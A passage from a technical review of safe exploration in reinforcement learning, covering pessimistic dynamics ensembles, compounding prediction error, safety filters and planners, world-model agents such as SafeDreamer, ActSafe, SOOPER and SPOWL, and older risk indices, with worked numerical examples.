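The theorem shows that in any safe state where at least one action has $\underline{Q}(s,a) \ge r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest $\underline{Q}$ is good. The bound on $C$ puts the true value of every bad action below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. A bad action's pessimistic value is no higher than its true value, so it cannot be the highest in that state.

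With rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is zero. Near states that the agent has visited, some action may well score above it. Far from the data, the set has to be wide to ensure that it contains the truth, so it probably also contains a disaster. Every action may then score below zero, and the theorem no longer applies.

The program averages over the models, but the theorem requires the worst case. Suppose four of five networks predict a next state worth 20, and the fifth predicts a fall, worth −10.6 (a penalty of 0.106 per step forever). The worst case of −10.6 would rule the action out, but the average of 13.9 makes it attractive. Thomas and colleagues report that the average worked better, probably because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. Averaging may be the right choice in practice, but the theorem does not cover it. The networks may not be calibrated either,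 since they share their data and can all be wrong in the same place. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, cites calibration studies in which inaccurate uncertainty estimates affected planning.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that draws $M$ plausible versions of the dynamics and requires the expected cost to stay below the limit in every one. In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the algorithm kept to the limit throughout training, while a variant that checked only the average model broke it in both. To keep exploring despite this caution, the algorithm also requires each new policy to pass through enough regions where the dynamics are uncertain, until no safe policy can do so.

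They prove that the method is safe with high probability if the dynamics model is a Gaussian process and

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\big(1 - e^{-d(B^2/2 + \phi)}\big)}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance that no sample is close to the truth, $d$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the true dynamics can depart from the prior model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness increases. With $\delta = 0.05$ and both $B$ and $\phi$ set to 2 for illustration, two state variables need about 8,900 samples and four need 27 million. The experiments used 30.

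A version with five neural networks has no guarantee, but it drove a real remote-controlled race car at 60 actions per second. Across three runs starting from recorded drives, it improved on the initial policy and stayed within the safety limit, while the average-only variant had higher collision costs.

### Errors that grow with distance

A longer look ahead would catch more dangers if the predictions stayed accurate. They usually don't, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Suppose a model is off by at most $\epsilon$ per step, and one step can multiply an existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the error is at most

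$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

which is the growth rate that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives for this *compounding error*. With $\epsilon$ = 1 cm and $L = 1.1$, the limit is 16 cm after 10 steps, 1.6 metres after 30 and about 1.4 kilometres after 100. These are worst cases, and in a system that damps disturbances ($L$ below 1) the error levels off. But a robot that balances on legs tends to amplify small differences.

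A drifting prediction can also leave the region covered by the model's training data, where the error per step is larger. And an agent that searches a flawed model for high reward will tend to find places where the model's errors make the predicted reward too high, which researchers call *model exploitation*.

The rollout length $H$ has to be long enough to reach the failure but short enough for the predictions to remain usefully accurate. If a fall takes 15 steps to become visible and the rollouts last 10, a rollout from the edge of the irrecoverable region ends with the robot still upright. The value function can account for the later fall only once other trajectories, real or imagined, have reached it. *Towards Safe World Models* notes more generally that a short rollout can be useful without establishing whether a long-term safety condition holds.

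In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues used a simple simulation to test how many steps ahead a method must look. A puck had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. It could stop within one step in the first version but needed 13 steps in the second, where its top speed was 0.025 per step and it could lose only 0.002 per step. A method that checked only the next transition prevented most failures in the first version but not in the second. Their method checked a rollout of several steps before each action and came close to zero failures in both. Once the rollout was long enough, extending it took more computing time and prevented few further failures, as expected from the braking-car argument.

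The limit on $H$ also depends on how the networks are built. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) studies agents that learn only from recorded data. Layer normalisation, a standard technique for rescaling the signals inside a network, kept prediction errors under control, whereas they exploded in 16 of 18 setups without it. The method ends a rollout when the ensemble's uncertainty crosses a threshold, so $H$ can vary between rollouts. These results weaken the case for very short horizons, although an agent that learns from a fixed dataset does not have to keep a robot upright while its model is still poor.

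### Planning before every action

SMBPO uses its model only for training. On the robot, the policy network picks each action and nothing checks it. *Model predictive control* uses the model at every step. The controller searches for the best sequence of actions over the next few steps, carries out only the first one, and starts the search again from the state that results. Thomas and colleagues decided against it because the search may be too slow for a robot, and because a planner that considers only reward within a short horizon can miss actions that pay off later. (SMBPO moves the computing to the training phase, where one run took up to 72 hours on a graphics card.)

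Xu and colleagues combine the two. Their policy normally acts on its own, and the planner takes over only when a classifier flags the imagined rollout as dangerous. The classifier is trained on human labels, so nobody has to write a formula for unsafe states. A person needed about 0.1 seconds per label, and the labelling phase took three to five hours per task. The person marked only the obstacle itself, and they used the dynamics model to identify the earlier states that led to it.

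A planner that merely prefers safe sequences can still choose a risky one. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, turn the preference into a hard requirement. The policy proposes an action $u_t$, and a solver looks for the plan $v_0, \dots, v_{N-1}$ whose first action is as close as possible to it:

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \|u_t - v_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{E}^{(i)}_k \subseteq X \ \text{ and } \ \mathcal{E}^{(i)}_N \subseteq X_{\text{term}} \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } i$$

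$X$ is the set of allowed states, and $\mathcal{E}^{(i)}_k$ is an ellipsoid that should contain the real state $k$ steps from now, according to network $i$. At each step, the program transforms the ellipsoid according to the predicted dynamics and enlarges it by the network's own uncertainty, so the ellipsoids form a tube around the planned path. A feedback rule steers the system back towards the path, which keeps the tube from widening too fast. The program accepts a plan only if every network's tube stays within $X$ and ends in the terminal set $X_{\text{term}}$, where a simple backup policy can keep the system safe.

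If the solver finds no plan, the agent continues with the rest of the previous one, which still leads to the terminal set. The agent should therefore stay safe permanently, because it starts in a region the backup policy can handle and afterwards always has either a new plan or the remainder of an old one. This argument holds only if the ensemble captures the real trajectory, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption. They also estimate the terminal set generously, as the smallest convex region around all states where the solver had succeeded some time earlier, and this region can include untested states.

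In experiments on four simulated systems, from a pendulum to a drone, the solver usually failed in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case, with a two-jointed arm, it failed in about 39%. After $N$ failures in a row, the program replaces the hard constraints with heavy penalties, and the guarantee no longer holds. The method still had far fewer violations than five safe learning methods without a planner, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. Adding a rough physical model whose parameters were off by 20% cut violations by about another factor of ten, and eliminated them for the pendulum.

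The certificate takes a lot of computation because the agent has to solve the problem at every step, and the solver's work grows with the cube of the horizon. Looking twice as far ahead therefore takes eight times as long. To keep this manageable, Gronauer and colleagues gave the hidden layers of their networks at most 20 neurons, compared with 200 in SMBPO, and constrained no more than two state variables. They leave real robots to future work.

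### A linear model of one step

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, go to the other extreme. They learn no model of the full state. For each quantity that has to stay below a limit, such as a temperature or the closeness of a wall, they predict only its value one step ahead:

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

The vector $g(s)$, which tells how strongly each component of the action affects the quantity, comes from a network with just 10 hidden neurons. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the program needs no solver to find the closest action that respects the limit $C_{\lim}$. If the policy proposes $\mu$, the corrected action is

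$$a^* = \mu - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^{\top}\mu + \bar c(s) - C_{\lim}}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85 with a limit of 0.9, the policy proposes the velocity (1.0, 0.3), and $g = (0.1, 0)$. The predicted position is 0.95, which is 0.05 too far, so $\lambda = 0.05/0.01 = 5$ and the corrected velocity is (0.5, 0.3). The ball approaches the wall more slowly and keeps its sideways motion. With several limits, the program applies the correction with the largest $\lambda$. This solution is exact if at most one limit is active at a time.

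In four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, this layer prevented every violation in all ten runs, while penalties near the walls failed to do so at any setting. However, the network first learned $g$ from 1,000 episodes of random actions, which ended whenever the agent hit a boundary, and Dalal and colleagues do not count those hits. They argue that on a real plant the limits would be conservative and a backup controller would be ready to take over.

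The safety margin also matters. The ball's real boundary was at 1.0 rather than 0.9, and the spaceship's layer began to act 0.05 before the wall. This margin substitutes for looking ahead. In Xu and colleagues' slow-braking puck task, the puck travels roughly 0.15 before it stops, so a one-step check would need a margin of about that size. As with the turbine's humming limit, only someone who knows the dynamics can set the margin. When Gronauer and colleagues ran the layer on their own four systems, it matched their method only on the drone.

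### Staying where the model is reliable

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) keeps SMBPO's imagined rollouts but also counts it as a failure when an imagined agent enters a region where the model's prediction of the next state is too uncertain. The agent therefore learns to avoid both known dangers and places where the model is unreliable. A second threshold limits the uncertainty that accumulates along a rollout. A rollout that crosses it ends without counting as a failure, so rollout length varies with the quality of the model's predictions instead of being fixed at $H$, as in SMBPO.

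They also train a separate safety filter for use on the real system. In each state, the filter draws a flat boundary through the space of possible actions and moves any proposed action on the wrong side to the nearest allowed one. Dalal and colleagues' layer uses the same geometry, but this boundary reflects long simulated trajectories, so the filter can brake early without a hand-set margin. Training rewards the filter for keeping the agent safe and penalizes it for forbidding more than necessary. As real data come in, the model becomes reliable in more places and the next filter can allow more, much as SafeMDP's safe set grows, but without SafeMDP's proof.

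In a task where a cart with a balanced pole had to reach a goal at the edge of its track, the method failed at most once per run. On that task and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables, the comparison methods had at least 100 times as many failures. One of them, the same kind of model-based learner without the filter, earned more reward on both tasks. These counts exclude failures during initial data collection. On the walker, the reliable region grew less than on the cart and performance soon stopped improving, so Eisele and colleagues name exploration in high-dimensional systems as a limitation.

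## Training inside a learned world model

The dynamics models described so far take a short list of measurements, such as positions and velocities. A robot that navigates by camera instead receives thousands of pixel values, most of them irrelevant, and a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving or what has just left the picture. A world model compresses the images into an internal state and predicts how each action changes that state, along with the resulting reward and cost. The policy can then train on imagined sequences of internal states, which take less computation to produce than images.

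### From images to imagined costs

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added safety costs to DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns inside a world model. They tested it mainly in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym in which simulated robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons among obstacles. The world model works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current image into a code $z_t$ of 48 variables, each with 48 possible values. In the racing tasks, an image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers.
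2. A recurrent network keeps a memory $h_t$ of earlier steps. Code and memory together form the model state $s_t$.
3. From the model state and the action, the network predicts the next code, $\hat z_{t+1}$, before the next image arrives.
4. Three decoders estimate the image $o_t$, the reward $r_t$ and the cost $c_t$ from the model state.

All parts train together on recorded sequences, by minimising

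$$\sum_t 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big[z_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)\big] + 0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\|\,\hat z_t\big] - \ln p(o_t|s_t) - \ln p(r_t|s_t) - \ln p(c_t|s_t)$$

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and sg marks the one that training holds fixed. The term with weight 0.5 pulls the prediction towards the code from the real image, and the term with weight 0.1 pulls the encoder towards codes that are easy to predict. The last three terms penalise the model for giving a low probability to the image, reward and cost that occurred.

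To train the policy, the program starts from recorded states and lets the policy act for 15 imagined steps. It adds up the predicted costs like this:

$$C^\lambda(s_t) = c(s_t) + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V_c(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, C^\lambda(s_{t+1})\big]$$

with $\lambda = 0.95$. At the last imagined step, $V_c$ takes the place of the sum. $V_c$ is a safety critic, so SafeDreamer doesn't replace the cheap risk estimate with a model. It uses the model for the next 15 steps and the critic for everything after them. The policy maximises reward minus a multiple of this cost, and the multiple grows while the cost is above the limit.

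Huang and colleagues also tried planning before every action. The planner simulates 500 action sequences, keeps those that meet the cost limit, shifts its search towards the most rewarding of them, and repeats this six times. If too few sequences meet the limit, it searches for the lowest cost instead. Planning earned more reward than the trained policy in a task with moving obstacles. In a pushing task, the trained policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly, which the planners had trouble discovering.

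The cost limit was 2 per episode, although the goal was zero, because a slightly inaccurate cost decoder can output a small positive cost even in a perfectly safe state. The planner accepts a sequence if its predicted cost, scaled up to a whole episode, is below the limit. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the total cost of the 15 imagined steps must therefore be below 2 × 15/1,000 = 0.03, an average of 0.002 per step. A sequence of safe states still passes if the decoder outputs 0.001 for each one, whereas with a limit of zero every sequence would fail. In tasks with simple sensor readings instead of images, Huang and colleagues calculated the cost from the reconstructed readings and could set the limit to zero.

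SafeDreamer's final policies had almost no cost in the five image-based tasks. Their cost was 94.3% lower than that of LAMBDA, an earlier world-model agent, and their reward was similar. The ablations (experiments that remove or change one part) suggest that the low cost depends on the quality of the internal state. When Huang and colleagues removed the image-reconstruction term, the cost did not fall. A larger code reduced the cost further, and so did giving more weight to the rare unsafe steps when training the cost decoder. But SafeDreamer does not guarantee safety during training, and it collects its first data with a random policy.

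### Wrong predictions, missing hazards and exploited errors

Suppose a robot trained this way knocks over a vase. *Towards Safe World Models* separates several possible causes that look the same from outside, and attributes the failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. The training data may never have shown what happens when the robot passes close to a vase. The data may have been adequate, but the model still predicted a clear path. Or the prediction may have been right, but the cost function didn't include vases. In that last case a better model wouldn't help, because the accident was already predicted and the planner had no penalty for it.

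Compression can cause a similar problem. An encoder that keeps only what the task needs can discard features that matter for safety but don't affect reward.

Model exploitation affects predicted costs as well as predicted rewards. Suppose 500 action sequences all have a true expected cost of 0.5, and the model's estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the lowest estimate will be about 0.2 on average, and about three sequences will pass a limit of 0.25 even though their true expected cost is twice the limit. The planner chooses only from the sequences that pass. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the plans the planner selects, so the survey does not accept average calibration as evidence that those plans are safe.

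The usual remedy is pessimism, which adds a margin to each cost estimate that grows with the model's uncertainty. A margin of two standard deviations would raise the lowest estimate to about 0.4 and rule out all 500 sequences. This works only if the program can estimate roughly how large its errors are, and it does nothing about a hazard that the cost function omits. Few experiments in the works the survey covers measure both the model's confidence in hazardous situations and the risk of the plans chosen from its predictions.

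### ActSafe: curious about the model, pessimistic about cost

Pessimism alone would keep an agent where it already is. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, use the model's uncertainty twice, as a reward for exploring and as an extra cost. In each episode of the exploration phase, the algorithm looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t \|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f' \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi, f') \le d$$

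$\mathcal{Q}_n$ is the set of dynamics models that fit the data so far, $\sigma_{n-1}$ is the model uncertainty after the previous episode, $J_c$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit on that cost. The policy must keep $J_c$ within $d$ even under the worst model in $\mathcal{Q}_n$. Among policies that meet this constraint, the algorithm favours those that visit the states with the highest uncertainty. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising the task reward under the same constraint.

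The theory assumes a starting set of policies known to be safe, a known limit on how fast the dynamics and costs can change, and dynamics that a Gaussian process can represent. Under these assumptions, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the cost limit. They also prove that after enough episodes the policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best one in the set that the agent could safely reach. Their bound on the number of episodes needed grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The bound shows that the exploration phase ends, but it is impractical for planning experiments.

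For camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of world models. They add a tunable multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost instead of searching for the worst model. The proof does not cover this version. Suppose the limit is 25, the multiple is 2, and a policy has a predicted cost of 15. The policy is allowed if the disagreement along its path adds up to 4, for a total of 23, but not if it adds up to 6, for a total of 27. The agent can therefore move towards unfamiliar states only while the predicted cost plus the penalty for disagreement stays within the limit.

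On two small control problems with Gaussian processes, ActSafe did not violate the safety constraints during ten episodes of exploration. The same algorithm without pessimism violated them, but earned more reward afterwards. On tasks with image observations, the choice of solver also made a large difference. ActSafe uses a *log barrier*, a penalty that grows without bound as the policy approaches the safety limit. When As and colleagues replaced it with the kind of growing penalty that SafeDreamer uses, the agent did not stay within the limit throughout training, even though both versions started with the same data.

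The exploration reward mattered in tasks that give a reward only near the goal, where an agent that pursued only the task reward did much worse. The safety constraint can also reduce the exploration needed. On a cart-and-pole task, ActSafe found a good policy after one million exploration steps, while an unconstrained explorer needed 1.25 million because it also spent time in unsafe states where there was nothing to gain.

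### SOOPER: a cost budget and a policy to fall back on

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, checks each action during the episode, whereas ActSafe checks a whole policy before the episode begins. SOOPER's inputs are a cost budget $d$, a calibrated dynamics model and a *prior policy* $\hat\pi$. The prior policy may perform the task badly, but it is cautious enough to stay within the budget under every dynamics model considered plausible at the start.

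The agent keeps a running total of the discounted cost so far. Before each action it calculates

$$\Phi = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau) + \gamma^t\, Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t)$$

$Q_c^{\hat\pi}$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes action $a_t$ now and follows the prior policy from then on. The program computes it by running the prior policy in the average model and adding a penalty for uncertainty at every step. If $\Phi$ is below $d$, the agent takes its own action; otherwise, it takes the prior policy's action.

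For example, suppose $d = 5$, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the agent has accumulated a discounted cost of 2 after 20 steps. A proposed action with a pessimistic future cost of 3 gives $\Phi = 2 + 0.82 \times 3 = 4.5$, so the agent may take it. An action with a future cost of 4 gives 5.3, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. The agent can therefore visit states that the prior policy would avoid, but only if the prior policy could bring it back within the remaining budget.

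The safety theorem follows from this rule. If the model is calibrated and the prior policy is as safe as assumed, with high probability the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The actual cost of an episode can still exceed the budget. The paper leaves guarantees about particular dangerous states to future work.

The policy trains on runs simulated in the learned model, and each run ends where the prior policy would have taken over. As data accumulate, the penalty for uncertainty shrinks, so more actions pass the check and more policies become usable. ActSafe may perform arbitrarily badly at the task while it explores. For SOOPER, a second theorem limits the total reward lost over $N$ episodes, compared with the best safe policy, to the order of $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics. This limit guarantees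 that the average loss per episode goes to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$, which holds for very smooth dynamics but not for every kernel.

In the experiments, SOOPER respected its limit throughout training in five simulated tasks and on a real race car. On the car, its final reward was roughly twice the prior policy's, averaged over five runs. The ablations show which part does what:

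- When a standard constrained learner replaced SOOPER's own training method, the action check still kept costs within the limit, but learning was slower and the final reward lower. The check alone is enough for safety.
- Without the early endings in imagination, costs stayed high in two tasks, because nothing in training told the policy that it was triggering the prior.
- A hand-written backup policy that simply brakes also kept the robot within its limit, but the agent learned more slowly than with a prior policy trained on an easier version of the task. Agents that started from scratch failed to learn the task in 200 episodes, even with a safe policy to fall back on. The prior's main value here was as a starting point for learning.
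- A smaller charge for uncertainty gave more reward, while a larger one kept the constraint more reliably.

### SPOWL: plan only when the plan beats the policy

Both of these methods need someone to set a limit. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports that no fixed limit worked well for a planner. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the safety critic gives every plan a high cost. A strict limit then rejects every plan, and the agent barely explores. With a loose limit, violations rise steeply. Leaving out the critic and counting only the predicted cost of the next three steps does not solve this either, because one violation every three steps adds up to about 70 in a 200-step episode.

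Their algorithm, SPOWL, compares each plan with its own policy instead. It takes sensor readings rather than images, and it learns a policy that aims for almost no cost. At each step it works as follows:

1. Imagine several three-step sequences chosen by the policy, and calculate their average reward and average cost, including the critics' estimates of what comes later.
2. Search for other sequences with at least that reward and at most that cost.
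3. Compare the first action of the resulting plan with the policy's action. Use the plan's action only if the reward critic rates it at least as high and the safety critic rates it no more costly.

The standard tightens automatically as the policy becomes safer. But because it is relative, at the start of training it permits plans as dangerous as an untrained policy. Latyshev and colleagues offer no safety theorem and acknowledge that violations may occur early in training.

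In ablations, adaptive thresholds balanced reward and cost better than any fixed one. Switching between planning and the policy generally did better than using either alone, and more than 60% of the actions came from planning. Planning helped most when the robot had to push an object. The policy was better at controlling a four-legged robot, whose movements the model took longer to learn.

SPOWL's world model has no observation decoder, and adding one lowered the reward without improving safety, whereas SafeDreamer could not reduce its safety cost without one. The different inputs probably explain this apparent contradiction. SPOWL's readings include distances to obstacles, so its encoder has less information to lose than one that processes camera images.

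SPOWL's final policies had low costs in seven tasks, between 0.3 and 5.4 per episode, and earned more reward than SafeDreamer in all of them. Its costs during training were less impressive, averaging between 0.010 and 0.029 per step, or roughly 50,000 to 140,000 per run of five million steps. SafeDreamer had a lower average in five of the seven tasks, but in some it hardly learned the task, and a robot that barely moves has few collisions.

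### Learning about danger without dangerous data

Latyshev and colleagues point out that an agent has to visit dangerous states to model danger accurately, but it can't avoid all of them unless it already knows about them. SPOWL allows violations early on so that the agent can learn.

Pessimism solves part of the problem. An agent that avoids whatever it cannot predict can do without an accurate model of a crash, as long as it has an accurate model of the states it knows and a reliable signal of where they end. But it still needs a safe place to start, and a neural network with random initial weights doesn't provide one.

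As and colleagues therefore give their image-based agents 200,000 steps of initial data collection (200 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 4% of the training data) in which safety does not count. They have in mind a supervised setting, where the agent can still collect dangerous data but accidents do little harm. A simulator can serve the same purpose. In another experiment, ActSafe trained for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment and then continued in a version with different motors or floor damping. Without pessimism and the log barrier, the transfer was not always safe.

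SOOPER gets its knowledge from a prior policy. This policy can be trained on recorded data or in a simulator, with a penalty for actions whose outcomes depend strongly on uncertain physical parameters. For the race car, about ten minutes of recorded driving (25,000 transitions) was enough, but a policy from a simulator did that driving, so the initial caution still came from equations someone wrote for how a car moves. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains entirely on recorded data. Its version of DreamerV3 learns from logged driving with overhead images of the road, and the driving policy then trains on imagined sequences that include safety estimates.

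Recorded data can teach an agent how a car responds to steering without teaching it the cost assigned to a collision. The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER assume the cost function is known, much as SMBPO relies on an engineer's list of unsafe states. A learned cost function needs examples of failures, which are rare. In one of SPOWL's tasks, the average cost is 0.013 per step, so a network that always outputs zero is right about 99% of the time. SOOPER's extension to unknown costs adds a margin for uncertainty in the cost prediction. But if that uncertainty comes from an ensemble whose training data contains no failures, the networks may all predict zero, and the estimated uncertainty would then be low. A cautious policy can therefore record enough data to train the dynamics model but too few failures to train the cost model.

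## Risk indices computed from what the agent already records

An agent that learns by trial and error calculates how far off its reward predictions were. It may also count how often each action led to each state and store the states it has visited. Several older methods use such records to compute a risk index, a number meant to indicate how dangerous a state or action is, without simulating a future trajectory. These methods need little extra computing, and most can work without a recorded failure, but their indices don't always measure danger.

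### Unpredictable outcomes

Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, rates an action as risky if its outcome is hard to predict or if it pays badly compared with the alternatives:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = \lambda H(s,a) - (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[R(s,a)]}{\max_{a'}|\mathbb{E}[R(s,a')]|}$$

$H$ is the *entropy* of the next state, $-\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\ln T(s,a,s')$. It is zero when the next state is certain and highest when all possible next states are equally likely. The second term uses the expected immediate reward. García and Fernández's survey calls this the expected return, but Law does not include later rewards in it. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

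The agent then combines the risk with $Q(s,a)$, its usual estimate of the total future reward:

$$U(s,a) = p\,\big(1-\text{Risk}(s,a)\big) + (1-p)\,Q(s,a)$$

The agent picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{U/\tau}$, so when $\tau$ is small it almost always chooses the action with the highest $U$. Law calls the method model-based because the entropy requires transition probabilities, but a table of counts is enough to estimate these.

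Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, do without transition probabilities. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already calculate a prediction error at every step:

$$\delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

This is the reward just received plus the value now expected, minus the value predicted one step earlier. Gehring and Precup keep a running average of its size, with a minus sign, and call it *controllability*:

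$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\big(|\delta| + C(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\alpha'$ is a small step size. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \omega C(s,a)$, where $\omega$ sets the weight given to predictability. If the values are stored in a table, each update takes only a few extra operations because $\delta$ is already available.

### Two actions with the same average

Gehring and Precup used a test grid in which leaving an ordinary cell gives a reward of −1, and leaving a slippery cell gives a random reward between −12 and 10 that also averages −1. In a simplified version, action A always earns −1 and leads to one known cell, while action B earns either 10 or −12 with equal probability and leads to a different cell in each case. The episode then ends, so both actions are worth −1 on average and an ordinary agent has no reason to prefer either.

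| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return $Q$ | −1 | −1 |
| Entropy of the next state | 0 | 0.69 |
| Law's risk ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Law's utility $U$ ($p = 0.6$) | −0.10 | −0.31 |
| Average size of the prediction error | 0 | 11 |
| $Q + \omega C$ ($\omega = 0.1$) | −1.0 | −2.1 |

With $\tau = 0.05$, the value in Law's experiments, the agent picks A 98.5% of the time instead of half the time. Gehring and Precup's rule always picks A, and would switch to B only if B's average return were more than 1.1 points higher than A's.

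The two indices agree here, but they measure different things. If B's reward were 0 or −2 instead, its average prediction error would fall from 11 to 1. Its entropy would stay at 0.69, and so Law's index would not change, because entropy depends on how likely the outcomes are and not on how much they differ. In Gehring and Precup's original grid, moves are deterministic and only the reward is random. Entropy is therefore zero everywhere, and Law's index would be the same for slippery and ordinary cells.

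### How the two indices performed

In that grid, the learned controllability values identified the slippery patches. The agent learned faster than a standard one, and its results varied less. Gehring and Precup also tested a simulated helicopter that had to hover in random wind, with 12 state variables and 256 possible actions. Over 50 runs, agents that used controllability learned much sooner to stay in the air. One bad action can crash a helicopter, and an agent that survives longer also has more time to learn. But with the high weight $\omega = 50$, the agent stayed too cautious and learned a suboptimal policy. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering $\omega$ as training goes on.

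Law used 400-cell grids with cliffs, where each move had a 20% chance of slipping into a neighbouring cell. When the agent knew the true transition probabilities, a mixture of risk and value earned more reward from the start than value alone. When it had to learn them, it took about twice as many episodes to reach the same training score. In the grid where the cliff was close to the route, its final policy could be worse than an agent's without the risk index.

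With $p$ set to 1, the agent considered only risk. It wandered for about 40,000 steps per episode and fell off the cliff in about 70% of episodes, or roughly once every 57,000 steps. The rate per step is very low, but the agent had no reason to head for the goal, so it kept walking until it either slipped off or happened to arrive.

### Variability is not harm

García and Fernández's survey uses a grid from Geibel and Wysotzki to show that a policy's return can vary little even when its risk is high. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and entering an error state ends the episode. If a policy fails with probability $q$ and rewards are not discounted, the variance of its return is $q(1-q)$. A policy that fails 10% of the time therefore has the same variance, 0.09, as one that fails 90% of the time, and a policy that always fails has zero variance.

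The same problem affects prediction errors. Once an agent has learned that an action always breaks its leg, it predicts the outcome correctly, so the action counts as perfectly controllable. Only the value $Q$ can then steer the agent away from that action, and only if the designer penalized the broken leg heavily enough. The reward term in Law's index also depends on such a penalty, and it covers only the next step, or the next two in the version used for the experiments.

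A predictable option can be the more dangerous one. Law describes an experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, could choose between a feeder that always gave three seeds and one that gave none or six with equal probability. At 19 °C, three seeds were enough to live on, and the birds preferred the constant feeder. At 1 °C, three seeds no longer covered the energy the birds used, and they preferred the variable feeder.

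According to the survey, the main drawback of both methods is that the agent has to learn the risk values from experience, so they offer little protection early in training. If $C$ starts at zero, for example, an action the agent has never tried looks perfectly controllable. After the first few tries, controllability does encourage some caution, because errors are also large where the agent has learned its values poorly. The agent then prefers actions whose results it already knows.

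More recent work in deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks, uses the same signal to encourage exploration instead of caution. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) trains one network to do the task and another to explore by looking for the first network's largest prediction errors, since those mark the most interesting transitions. Gehring and Precup had already noted that an agent could use their measure either way, depending on how much risk is tolerable. A large error shows only that the agent predicted badly, so deciding whether to seek out more such errors requires a separate estimate of the damage they could do.

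### Distance from remembered states

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, stores a list of states $s_j$, each with an action and an estimated value. The risk of a new state depends on its distance $d$ from the nearest stored one:

$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s,s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

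This index can give a warning before the first accident, but it requires a baseline policy, a controller that is safe but not very good. The algorithm works in two phases:

1. It imitates the baseline policy. Whenever it meets an unfamiliar state, it uses the baseline's action and stores the pair. The threshold $\theta$ is the average distance between consecutive states when the baseline is in control.
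2. It tries to improve. In a familiar state, it takes the stored action of the nearest remembered state, plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In an unfamiliar state, the baseline takes over until the agent is back on familiar ground. If the episode's total reward comes within 5% of the best so far, the algorithm keeps the noisy actions that turned out better than predicted and adds the new states to its memory.

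The familiar region therefore moves over time. In one of the four test tasks, a simulated car had to drive around an obstacle into a garage, and the baseline took the long way around. García and Fernández averaged ten runs of 500 attempts each. With $\sigma = 0.0009$, the car never hit anything but improved only slightly on the baseline. With $\sigma = 0.09$, it found the shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and scored about 6.1 points per attempt, compared with the baseline's 4.75, but it collided an average of 78.8 times per run, about once in every six attempts. With $\sigma = 0.9$, it collided more often and scored lower.

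So the takeover rule did not make exploration safe by itself. The noise level controlled most of the risk, and the best route came with many crashes. (PI-SRL still compared well with the two other learning methods in the test. One of them collided more often for a similar final performance.)

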